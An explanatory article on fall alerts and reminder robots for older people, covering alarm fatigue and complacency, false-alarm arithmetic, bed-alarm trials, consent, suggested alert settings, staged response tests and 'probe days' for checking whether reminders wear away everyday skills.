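One man recorded "I want to die today" on his doll and went out. Social workers didn't hear the message until the next day, which would probably have been too late if he had meant it. They rang, got no answer, rushed to his home and learned that he was out feeding pigeons. They concluded that he had used the doll to reach staff he thought were too busy to talk to him.

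### How people stop paying attention

A caregiver who sees her first red mark rings at once. By the tenth mark that turns out to be a cardigan, she finishes what she is doing first, and by the fiftieth she checks at the end of the day. Each delay is reasonable after so many false alarms, so telling her to be more vigilant will not help much. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites estimates of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80 per cent of which need no action. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a review of evidence from care facilities, found that caregivers' alarm fatigue accounted for about a fifth of the barriers researchers mentioned.

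The older person can tire of alerts too. If a robot keeps asking whether she is all right while she is reading, she learns to say yes without listening. After a real fall, dazed and embarrassed, she may say yes out of habit. She may also turn the volume down and miss the next question.

A device that seldom errs causes the opposite problem, because people stop checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems and finds that complacency arises when they have several things to do at once. They attend to the tasks that seem to need it, and a system that is usually right doesn't seem to. Both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not overcome it. People using imperfect decision aids also failed to act because the aid gave no warning, or acted on a warning that was wrong.

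A daughter who sees a green mark and skips her evening call may be making the first kind of error. The mark shows only that the doll has registered activity, and her mother may still have a fever or not have eaten. The mother may also become complacent and leave her phone in the kitchen because "the doll will call someone", even when she is in the bath and the doll is on the sofa.

Much of the research on complacency used simulated flying and similar tasks, so applying it to families is an inference. Experience with alarms in hospitals and care homes supports that inference. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of devices that sound when someone gets up. Some nursing homes abandoned the alarms because staff were waiting for them to sound instead of anticipating what residents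 needed. Families often believed that an alarm almost guaranteed there would be no fall.

In *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, hospital staff described alarms as a break from constant vigilance. Exhausted family carers need a break too, but they can safely relax only while the alerts work and somebody answers them. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommends Hyodol, told AFP that relatives might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents.

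### Why most fall alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the event it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a welfare centre monitors 50 people who each fall once a year. Its detector catches 95 per cent of falls and gives 0.1 false alarms per user per day. One false alarm every ten days sounds tolerable to each family, but the centre's staff get about five a day, and an alert for a real fall only about once a week.

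- Real alerts: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 a year.
- False alarms: 50 × 0.1 × 365 = 1,825 a year.
- Share of alerts that are real: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 1,825) = about 2.5 per cent.

Staff therefore receive about five alerts a day, and about 39 in every 40 are false. Making the detector catch every fall would barely help, because still only 2.7 per cent of alerts would be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 182.5 a year, would raise the share of real alerts to 47.5 ÷ 230, or about 21 per cent, and staff would receive four or five alerts a week.

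The result also depends on how often the users fall. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per resident per year. At that rate, about 4 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct before the cut and 31 per cent after it. A detector tested among people who fall often will therefore look more trustworthy than it will be among healthier people at home.

A tenfold cut in alerts usually means missing more falls, because the detector has to be stricter. Suppose the stricter detector catches 80 per cent of falls, or 40 of the 50. If staff worn down by five alerts a day respond promptly to only half of them, they quickly reach about 24 of the people who fall. If they respond promptly to nine in ten of the rarer alerts, they reach 36, so the stricter detector is better. But if they would have responded promptly to nine in ten anyway, the original detector is better, because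 they would have reached 43. The choice depends on how staff respond, which a centre has to measure.

### What happened with bed and chair alarms

Hospitals have used a simpler alert for decades. When a patient starts to get up, a pressure pad under her triggers an alarm in the room or on a nurse's pager, so that a nurse can reach her before she falls. In 2012 Ronald Shorr of the University of Florida and colleagues published a trial covering 27,672 patients over 18 months in 16 nursing units of one American hospital. Half the units received training and technical support to use bed alarms, while the others had alarms available but nobody promoted them.

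The supported units used alarms for about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, and the others for fewer than 2. Falls did not decrease. The risk ratio was 1.09 (95 per cent interval 0.85 to 1.53), slightly worse with alarms. Injuries and the use of physical restraints did not differ either. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms*, Shorr's team blamed alarm fatigue, and Shorr compared bed alarms to car alarms, which people hear so often that they stop reacting.

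Later trials had similar results. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls*, Haines, Stephen and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 randomised trials and found that the fall rate with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (interval 0.83 to 1.04). The rate of falls with injury was the same. At best, this estimate amounts to about two fewer falls a year on a full 30-bed ward.

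Non-randomised studies showed better results for alarms, but Haines and colleagues found signs that some researchers had stopped collecting data when fall rates happened to be low. In studies where researchers had not registered their plans beforehand, fall rates were unusually low at the very end of the alarm period. Buyers should therefore be wary when a robot company offers only before-and-after figures from its own customers.

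Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne either to cut alarm use below 3 per cent of patient-days or to stop using alarms altogether. Managers and clinicians had agreed in advance to tolerate up to two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days, an increase of about a fifth over the roughly 10 falls on wards with their usual alarms. Cutting use narrowly met that standard. The estimated increase was 0.22 falls, but the researchers could not rule out an increase of almost exactly 2. For stopping altogether, the upper limit was 3.68, so it remains unclear whether the increase would be tolerable. Many wards also did not keep to their assigned targets.

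Patients on wards that tried to eliminate alarms reported fewer sleep disturbances from alarms but did not rate their sleep better overall. Alarms also do not seem to reassure patients much. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) note in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* that falls alarms did not change patients' fear of falling.

Alarm fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Pu and colleagues cite observations that 52 per cent of alarms were false and that nurses not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. A frail person can stand up and fall in a few seconds, so a nurse who responds to the alarm may still arrive too late.

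A robot that reports a fall afterwards has a different purpose, which is to shorten the time someone spends on the floor, and these trials don't show that it fails. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, a study of people over 90, cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor, probably because those with the worst impairment were least likely to summon help. Automatic alerts could help them most, but only if somebody responds.

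### When being watched feels demeaning

Questionnaires tended to find that patients considered alarms comfortable and unobtrusive. In interviews, however, Stephen and colleagues report that patients far more often described feeling offended, restricted or needlessly watched than feeling reassured. Some staff hovered over patients who kept setting off the alarm. In one study, 30 per cent of patients and relatives regarded alarms as a form of restraint, compared with 21 per cent of staff. A woman who sits still all afternoon to avoid setting off an alarm has lost freedom, even though the alarm does not physically restrain her. *Appendix PP State Operations Manual*, guidance for inspectors of American nursing homes, defines freedom of movement as any change of position that a person can physically control, which is broad enough to cover her case.

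Consent is often missing too. According to *bed alarms in hospitalized patients*, a post on the geriatric care blog GeriPal, hospitals generally did not ask older patients' permission before fitting an alarm. Something similar can happen with a doll. The Korean fieldworkers watched staff install a Hyodol for Gye-Hak, an 88-year-old who lived alone. Her son was wary at first but brightened when he heard that he could follow her activity on his phone, and the staff gave him access. The account of the visit does not mention anyone asking Gye-Hak whether she wanted this.

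Adults can be monitored without being treated as children. People with diabetes, for example, share their glucose readings with clinics. A fall alert covers only one risk, but a daily record of a woman's meals, sleep and mood is more like what parents keep for a baby, even if she once agreed to it. Such a record can also turn a companion into a warden, which some people in earlier studies disliked.

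*A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a survey of 245 Belgians aged 60 and over who were willing to share data from sensors at home and to take part in decisions about the monitoring. In a South Korean survey, 170 older people preferred to share data with family and hospitals. A family setting up a doll should therefore tell its owner explicitly if the manufacturer's employees will see her data.

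How a caregiver responds to a false alarm also matters. Asking a woman "Why haven't you moved since lunch?" makes her justify sitting in her own chair. The caregiver could instead say "Your doll has lost its signal, so I'm ringing to check that it works", which makes clear that the device is at fault.

Stephen and colleagues report that where nursing homes discussed alarms openly with residents and families, staff considered falls "less important than taking people's freedom away". *Tag F689* (2022), American guidance on preventing accidents in nursing homes, gives the example of a new resident with a history of falls. Staff use an alarm while they learn her routines, then remove it and deal with the reasons she gets up, such as reaching for something. A family could likewise use a robot's alerts while learning a parent's habits, then switch off those they do not need.

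### Choosing the settings

There appears to be no published standard for alert settings on companion robots, so the values below are suggestions to test. They assume that the person using the robot helps choose them, if she is able.

| Setting | Lives alone, no dementia | Care home resident with advanced dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for "no movement" | A little longer than her longest usual rest | Based on her routine, and reviewed monthly |
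| Who hears first | The person herself | The aide on duty |
| Time to cancel | 1 minute after a suspected fall, 10 minutes for no movement | None; the aide looks in |
| Escalation | A named relative, then a neighbour after 5 minutes, then a staffed alarm centre after 10 | The nurse in charge after 2 minutes |
| Quiet hours | Routine messages wait until morning | The same, with no sound in her room at night |

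To choose how long the robot should wait before sending an alert, the family can record its data for two weeks with alerts turned off. Suppose a two-hour limit would have produced 11 false alarms in that time, a three-hour limit four, and a four-hour limit one. Four hours is then a reasonable choice, but the older person might lie on the floor for four hours before anyone is alerted. A pendant or a spoken call for help would be much faster for someone who can use it. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* proposes combining fixed rules with a language model that considers the circumstances. This might reduce false alarms, but it could also hold back a real alert, so it needs the same testing as any other threshold.

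If the person can answer for herself, the robot should ask her before it alerts anyone, for example "I haven't noticed you moving since two. Shall I ring Marta?" After that, one named person should receive the alert. Stephen and colleagues describe care homes where alarms went to everyone and responses were uncoordinated. In one worker's words, "everybody's supposed to be listening". Some staff elsewhere preferred alerts throughout the building because alerting named individuals overburdened a few of them, so a home should rotate the duty.

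Giving users time to cancel an alert would reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. If the 50 users in the earlier example cancelled four out of five, the number reaching staff would fall from 1,825 to 365 a year, and about 11.5 per cent of the alerts staff received would be real. But users would then have to respond to the false alarms, so it is better to correct the threshold first. If nobody cancels, the alert should go out, because a person who is confused or unconscious cannot ask for help. If a user cancels after a suspected fall and the robot then detects no movement for ten minutes, it should ask again.

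The person who receives an alert should press a button to show that they are dealing with it. If they don't, the alert should pass to the next person. Without that step, a daughter and a care manager with the same app can each assume that the other has called. The owner should also agree beforehand who holds a key, so that nobody breaks down the door over a false alarm.

At night, a low-battery alert can wait until eight in the morning, but an alert about a suspected fall or a call for help should go immediately to someone on duty, not to a caregiver whose shift has ended. If nobody is on duty at night, the family should tell the owner, because she may be relying on the robot to get help.

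Whatever the alert settings, families can reduce complacency by keeping a regular call or visit that does not depend on what the app shows. Designers can help by replacing the green mark with a plain statement such as "Movement in the living room 20 minutes ago", and by treating a lost connection as a fault for someone to fix that day.

### Testing the settings with staged events

Whoever runs the system can stage events that trigger alerts to check whether people respond. Staff should know that tests will happen but not when. The robot's owner should agree to each test, and nobody should ask her to fall.

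1. Choose about 20 events spread over a month, including evenings and weekends. Put the robot face down, cover it with a cardigan, have the owner call for help in the agreed words, or use the manufacturer's test function for a fall.
2. Unplug a few robots as well, and count the hours until anybody notices. This tests complacency directly, because the app shows no emergency.
3. For each event write down four times: when it began, when the alert went out, when somebody acknowledged it, and when somebody spoke to the owner.
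4. Keep a log of ordinary alerts too, noting whether each was real and what caused it. Ask the owners how the calls felt.
5. Change one setting at a time and repeat the test.

The alarm centre needs to know about the test so that it does not send an ambulance. Staff should ring the owner exactly as they would after a real alert. In the invented results below, the centre aims to speak to the owner within 15 minutes in at least 90 per cent of events.

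| | Weekday daytime (12 events) | Evenings and weekends (8 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert went out | 12 | 7 |
| Somebody acknowledged it within 5 minutes | 10 | 2 |
| Somebody spoke to the owner within 15 minutes | 11 | 3 |
| Median time until somebody spoke to her | 6 minutes | 52 minutes |

The centre meets its aim during the day and fails badly outside working hours. Seven of the eight evening and weekend alerts went out, but to caregivers who had finished work, so the sensors are not the main problem. Raising the sensitivity would only send more messages to people who are not there, so the manager routes these alerts to a duty phone and repeats the test. She also looks into the alert that never went out. Hyodol uploads its data every ten minutes and does not respond to its user during uploads, and a similar gap may have stopped the alert.

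Staff who expect a test may answer faster than usual, so it is useful to compare their response times with those in the log of ordinary alerts. With only 20 events, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15 per cent even if somebody responded in time to all of them. The centre should therefore repeat the test every few months, and whenever a new caregiver takes over, the software changes or the funding comes up for renewal.

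## Keeping everyday skills while the robot helps

Unlike alerts, which call someone else when something may be wrong, reminders are addressed to the older person, often several times a day, and over months they can change what she does unaided. Suppose that every morning for a year, a robot has reminded a woman to take her walk, and she now walks more often than she used to. She and her daughter don't know whether she would still go out if the robot broke down, because all their records come from days when it was working.

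### How help can wear away a skill

People who get more help than they need lose practice, as Wilson and Tickle-Degnen warned. They may also lose confidence if they take the help as a sign that they can't cope.

Other people may even reward someone for needing help, a possibility that the psychologist Margret Baltes studied for years. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, recorded 1,428 actions by 17 staff and 36 residents over 23 days. Residents most often acted independently, while staff most often supported dependence. Even when a resident did something for herself, staff were more likely to take over than to encourage her to carry on.

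Baltes described the pattern as a dependence-support script, in which people respond immediately to an older person who needs help. In the accompanying independence-ignore script, they pay little attention to one who is managing. Both scripts appeared in private homes and institutions, and among relatives and staff. A lonely resident may therefore get company most reliably when struggling with a task such as fastening a button.

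Observation alone can't show that the attention makes people more dependent, since staff may be helping those who are already declining. Attempts to change the scripts provide better evidence, because older people did more for themselves afterwards.

In a trial published in 1982, *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Avorn and Langer randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups and tested them on a simple jigsaw puzzle. During the practice sessions, someone helped the first group do the puzzle and someone only encouraged the second, while the third was left alone. Afterwards, the residents who had received help did worse than those in either of the other groups.

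The helped residents had spent more time with puzzles than those who had no sessions, so lack of practice cannot explain their result. More likely, they learned from being helped that they needed help. However, the groups were small, and a few puzzle sessions are very different from years of dressing or cooking.

A robot can follow Baltes's script, in which dependence gets attention and independence is ignored, if its designers program it to speak only when its owner has not done something. Such a robot speaks to her in a friendly voice when she forgets lunch but stays silent when she cooks it. The Hyodol doll gives its owner some attention for finishing a task by asking her to hold its hand after she takes her medicine. It would support her independence better if it responded just as warmly when she took the tablet before the reminder.

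### What reminders do to habits and memory

In *Beyond Self-Tracking and Reminders* (2015), Stawarz, Cox and Blandford followed 133 people for four weeks as they took up a new daily task. Reminders helped people repeat the task but made it harder for the task to become a habit, something people do almost automatically in response to a cue. Linking the task to an existing daily event made it more automatic. Reminders probably hinder habits because people learn to respond to the reminder, and stop doing the task when the reminders stop.

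This suggests that a robot should say "You usually walk after breakfast" instead of "It's ten o'clock, time for your walk", so that breakfast can eventually replace the robot as the cue. But that evidence did not come from older people with memory problems. In *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* (2022), participants practised "when this happens, I will do that" plans in a single session. Older adults showed a moderate but statistically uncertain improvement at first, and no significant benefit later or on new tasks. One conversation about walking after breakfast is therefore unlikely to be enough.

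People whose memory is failing have more to gain from reminders. *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2021), by Michael Scullin's team at Baylor University, studied 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. According to Baylor University's *Older Adults Can Improve Prospective Memory Functioning Using Smartphone Technology*, participants were aged 55 to 92 and learned to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder on a phone. After four weeks they reported better prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. Participants who used the apps more also showed greater improvement in everyday activities (p = 0.049).

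Both groups had a memory aid, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one. People who were coping better may also have found the phone easier to use. Four weeks is also too short to learn much about over-reliance. The University of Texas at Austin describes a planned follow-up with 200 people that will test whether the benefits last.

*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (2026) reports a pilot trial of voice assistants for people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. After 12 weeks, participants in the programme used more memory strategies than the control group. The difference may come from using the assistant's alarms, lists and calendars rather than from any improvement in participants' own abilities.

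In a small laboratory study, *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia completed more everyday tasks and did less checking when they used the app. Checking is one of the inefficient behaviors in the title, but without the app, the people who checked more also completed more tasks, so it was probably a useful strategy for them. Someone who stops checking because her phone reminds her will lack that strategy when the battery runs out.

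The largest trial is somewhat reassuring. In *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden to usual care, with or without a tablet app. The app reminded them about medicines and appointments and offered memory games. Researchers scored participants from 0 to 8 on their ability to manage tasks such as shopping, cooking, money and medicines.

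| | With the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday skills at the start | 6.71 | 6.65 |
| Everyday skills after 18 months | 5.83 | 5.88 |
| Probability of taking both tracked medicines as prescribed, at 18 months | 47% | 39% |

Skills fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. The difference at 18 months was 0.05 points, with an interval from 0.30 worse to 0.21 better, so using the app is unlikely to cause a large loss of skill. The difference in medicine-taking could be due to chance.

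However, about 40 per cent of participants dropped out, and half the users with recorded data opened the app 125 times or fewer in the first year, about once every three days. A robot that speaks five times a day might have a stronger effect. Participants also still had the app when they were scored, so a woman who manages her medication only because the app reminds her may get the same score as one who remembers it herself.

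### Technology use and slower decline

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment than non-users (odds ratio 0.42, interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that followed people over time, users had a 26 per cent lower rate of cognitive decline (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.66 to 0.84). None of the studies linked technology to a higher risk of dementia.

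This is evidence against the idea that digital devices in general damage the ageing mind, but it doesn't show that they protect it. A man in the early stages of dementia may find his bank's website confusing and stop using it years before a doctor diagnoses him. A study would then count him as a non-user who declined, although the decline came first. Scientific American mentions a 1988 study that found Alzheimer's-like changes in the brains of people who had shown no symptoms. The studies that Benge and Scullin combined followed people for an average of 6.2 years, which may be too short to exclude those whose illness had already begun.

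*Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that older Americans who stopped shopping online then lost memory for events faster than others. Stopping may have deprived them of mental exercise, or their memory may already have been failing and made the shopping too difficult.

Users may also differ from non-users in wealth, health and social support. The link between digital technology use and cognition remained when Benge and Scullin (2026) took account of such differences in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, but the individual studies did so unevenly. Of 54 studies, 22 adjusted for health, 15 for socioeconomic status and 12 for social support. Benge stressed to Scientific American that "correlation is not causation".

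Even a proven benefit from using digital technology would not necessarily apply to a talking robot. Booking a train online requires a person to compare times, type and correct mistakes, whereas someone whose robot says "Your lunch is in the fridge" only has to listen. Benge and Scullin include reminders among the uses that might help people, but their data concern general use of computers, phones and the internet.

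### What robot studies have measured

There appears to be no published study of whether companion robots weaken everyday skills. The claim that they do is inferred from research on human help and on reminders. *How Well Do Older Adult Fitness Technologies Match User Needs and Preferences?* (Tacca, Vazquez Galvez and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier criticism that technology meant to assist older people can disrupt their routines and make them dependent, but this criticism is an argument rather than a measured result.

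Studies of robots in homes tend to be short or to measure something other than everyday skills. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people with dementia did mental exercises with a robot at home for one week. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 60 days of records from 64 owners of the Hyodol doll. Within three weeks, 51 of them were stroking and holding the doll much less, and 49 had almost stopped using its songs, quizzes and exercises after five days. Owners who ignore the doll are unlikely to become dependent on its quizzes. But the records don't show whether they kept following its reminders, which they hear whether or not they pick it up.

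Sometimes the help would matter more than keeping a skill. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that prompts Brian Marquis, 59, who has dementia and a brain injury, to exercise, eat lunch and drink water. His wife uses a wheelchair and has struggled to find enough home carers. If the robot prompted him less so that he could practise remembering lunch, he might not eat.

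### Help that matches the need

Most people are in a less clear-cut position than Marquis because they can do some things alone and need a hint for others. One design for them gives a stronger prompt only when a weaker one fails. COACH, a system from Alex Mihailidis's group in Toronto, did this for handwashing. A camera above the sink tracked the person's hands, and a computer worked out which step came next. If the person stalled, the system played a brief spoken prompt, then a more detailed one, then one with a video of the step, and finally called a caregiver.

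In a 2008 trial, six people with moderate to severe dementia washed their hands with and without COACH, a system that prompts them through the steps. With the system on, those with moderate dementia completed on average 11 per cent more steps without a caregiver's help and needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with a caregiver. They relied less on people but had not necessarily relearned how to wash their hands, since the system was still prompting them. Even so, a person who turns off the tap after a prompt is doing it herself, rather than having an aide do it for her.

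Wilson and Tickle-Degnen turn the same principle into a rule in their model of dignity. They take nine levels of assistance from occupational therapy, from a word of support at level 1 to doing the whole task at level 9. The robot estimates how much help the person needs on the same scale. It considers how much progress she has made, how long she has been stuck, and whether she asks for help or looks at it in confusion. Then, from the actions that would give correct help, it picks the one closest to her need:

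- Chosen action = the action *a* with the smallest value of |need − assistance(*a*)|.
- Autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance(*a*)|) ÷ *c*, where *c* is the largest possible gap between need and assistance.

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, regardless of which number is larger. The printed selection rule omits them, although the text and the autonomy formula make clear that Wilson and Tickle-Degnen intended them. A robot programmed with the printed rule would always give the most help available, because subtracting the largest number gives the smallest result.

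In their pill-sorting example, a first mistake suggests a need of 2, so the robot says it thinks there is a mistake. If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, the estimate rises to 3, and the robot suggests moving the blue pill to Tuesday. With nine levels, *c* is 8. Level 3 help for a level 3 need gives an autonomy score of (8 − 0) ÷ 8 = 1, while level 7 help would give (8 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

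The formula gives the same 0.5 to someone who needs level 7 help and gets level 3. Too much and too little help may be equally bad with a crossword, but too little is far worse with heart medicine. The score also describes only a single moment. If a woman needs a little more help each month and the robot always provides exactly what she needs, her autonomy score stays at 1 while her skill disappears. Designers could address this by having the robot offer one level less help than last time whenever a mistake would be harmless.

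Designers also have to decide how the robot should offer help, as well as how much to give. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), one participant said a robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked". "Your walk is next" and "Would you like your walk now?" give about the same amount of help, but a retired sergeant and a retired diplomat might prefer different ones.

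*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that gives people with dementia graded, user-controlled help with their medicines. It also says that too little research has tested how well robots help with everyday tasks in real homes. Meanwhile, families can try simpler aids such as large calendars and whiteboards, which let people check things for themselves. Participants in *Stakeholder Insights* said that people with early dementia did well with these.

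### Probe days

A probe day is a planned day when the robot skips a reminder that is safe to miss, so that the family can see what the person does unaided. Rosa, an invented example, is 81 and lives alone. She wants a robot to remind her each day to water her plants, collect the post, go for a walk, ring her sister, and write the next day's plans on the calendar.

Before the reminders start, she keeps a tick list of five daily tasks for a week, which makes 35 possible ticks. The reminders then run for eight weeks. Over the next four weeks, she has seven probe days, one for each day of the week, and her daughter compares them with seven ordinary days from the same period.

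| | Tasks done | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline week, no reminders | 28 of 35 | 80% |
| Reminders on, after eight weeks | 34 of 35 | 97% |
| Probe days, reminders off | 20 of 35 | 57% |

With the reminders on, Rosa does six more tasks a week than she did before the robot came, an improvement the manufacturer could truthfully advertise. On probe days, when the reminders are off, she does eight fewer than before, so losing the robot now would leave her worse off than if she had never had it.

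The fall from 28 to 20 does not prove that the robot caused the loss. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, and the true figure is probably higher because one bad morning can spoil all five tasks. Rosa may also have been waiting for the voice. If so, she would probably do better on the second of two probe days in a row, once she had noticed the silence. She is also three months older and may have been ill.

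Rosa should agree to the probe days beforehand, even if she asks not to know the dates. Secretly testing her and marking the results would treat her like a schoolchild. If she can't give formal consent, her carers should look for signs of assent or dissent and end the probe if she seems worried. Fall alerts stay on throughout.

### Telling the robot's effect from illness

Rosa's daughter can learn more by stopping the reminders at different times for different tasks. The reminders for plants and post stop at week 13, and those for the walk, the phone call and the calendar stop at week 17. Her daughter also needs a few tasks the robot has never mentioned, for comparison. Rosa has been ticking off two of these, making the bed and winding the clock, since the baseline week.

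| | Plants and post (of 14) | Walk, call and calendar (of 21) | Never reminded: bed and clock (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline week | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Probe days | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Week 13 | 8, reminders just stopped | 20, reminders on | 11 |
| Week 16 | 11 | 20, reminders on | 10 |
| Week 17 | 11 | 13, reminders just stopped | 11 |
| Week 20 | 12 | 17 | 10 |

Rosa's performance on each group of tasks drops when the reminders for that group stop, then recovers over the next three weeks as she gets back into practice. Her performance on the bed and clock tasks hardly changes. An illness would be unlikely to follow the daughter's timetable, so the reminders are the more likely cause, and the loss is reversible.

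Other patterns would have other explanations. If Rosa had an infection in week 14, she would probably neglect everything that week, including the bed. If she were developing dementia, the tasks without reminders would slip gradually, and the others would not recover after their reminders stopped. Her daughter should then turn the reminders back on, because Rosa now needs them, and arrange a medical assessment. If only the walk failed to recover, the weather or a sore knee would be worth checking first.

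To get results for a group, a manufacturer could recruit 60 willing users and draw lots to decide who stops non-essential reminders in the first month, the second or the third. The users still waiting to stop would show how age, illness and the season affect skills over the same weeks. The company should also include comparable people who never used the reminders, because everyone in the draw has already had time to lose skills.

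### What to do with the result

A drop on probe days is not always a reason to switch the robot off. Rosa may be content to rely on it for reminders about her plants, as many people rely on a phone to store their friends' numbers. She should know that she is giving up practice at remembering without it, though, especially if the robot is on loan or its funding will end. If she wants to keep the skill, the robot can wait until half an hour after her usual time and speak only if she hasn't done the task. At her baseline rate of 28 out of 35, she would need about seven reminders a week instead of 35. The robot would need a way to detect that she has done the task, such as a button she presses or a box she ticks on a screen.

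For someone like Rosa, a reasonable starting rule is to try delayed reminders if she does at least four fewer tasks on probe days than in the baseline week, and to repeat the probe after a month. The threshold of four is a judgement call. For someone with advancing dementia, it makes more sense to keep the reminders that work and use probe days rarely or not at all.

Nobody should turn off the robot's reminder for a critical medicine to test whether the person remembers it unaided. Missing a dose of insulin, a blood thinner, or a drug for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or a heart condition can do serious harm. A pharmacist can say which of the person's other medicines are also critical. Reminders about turning off the stove and going to hospital appointments should stay on too, as should reminders to eat and drink for anyone who is frail or losing weight.

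The family can check whether she knows her medicines without turning off the robot's reminders. Half an hour before the evening reminder, someone can ask, "What do you take tonight, and when?" An occupational therapist can also ask her to sort a week's tablets into a box, then check every compartment before she takes any. If she gets it wrong, she has not missed a dose, and the therapist can see whether she needs a hint, a clearer label or someone to fill the box for her.
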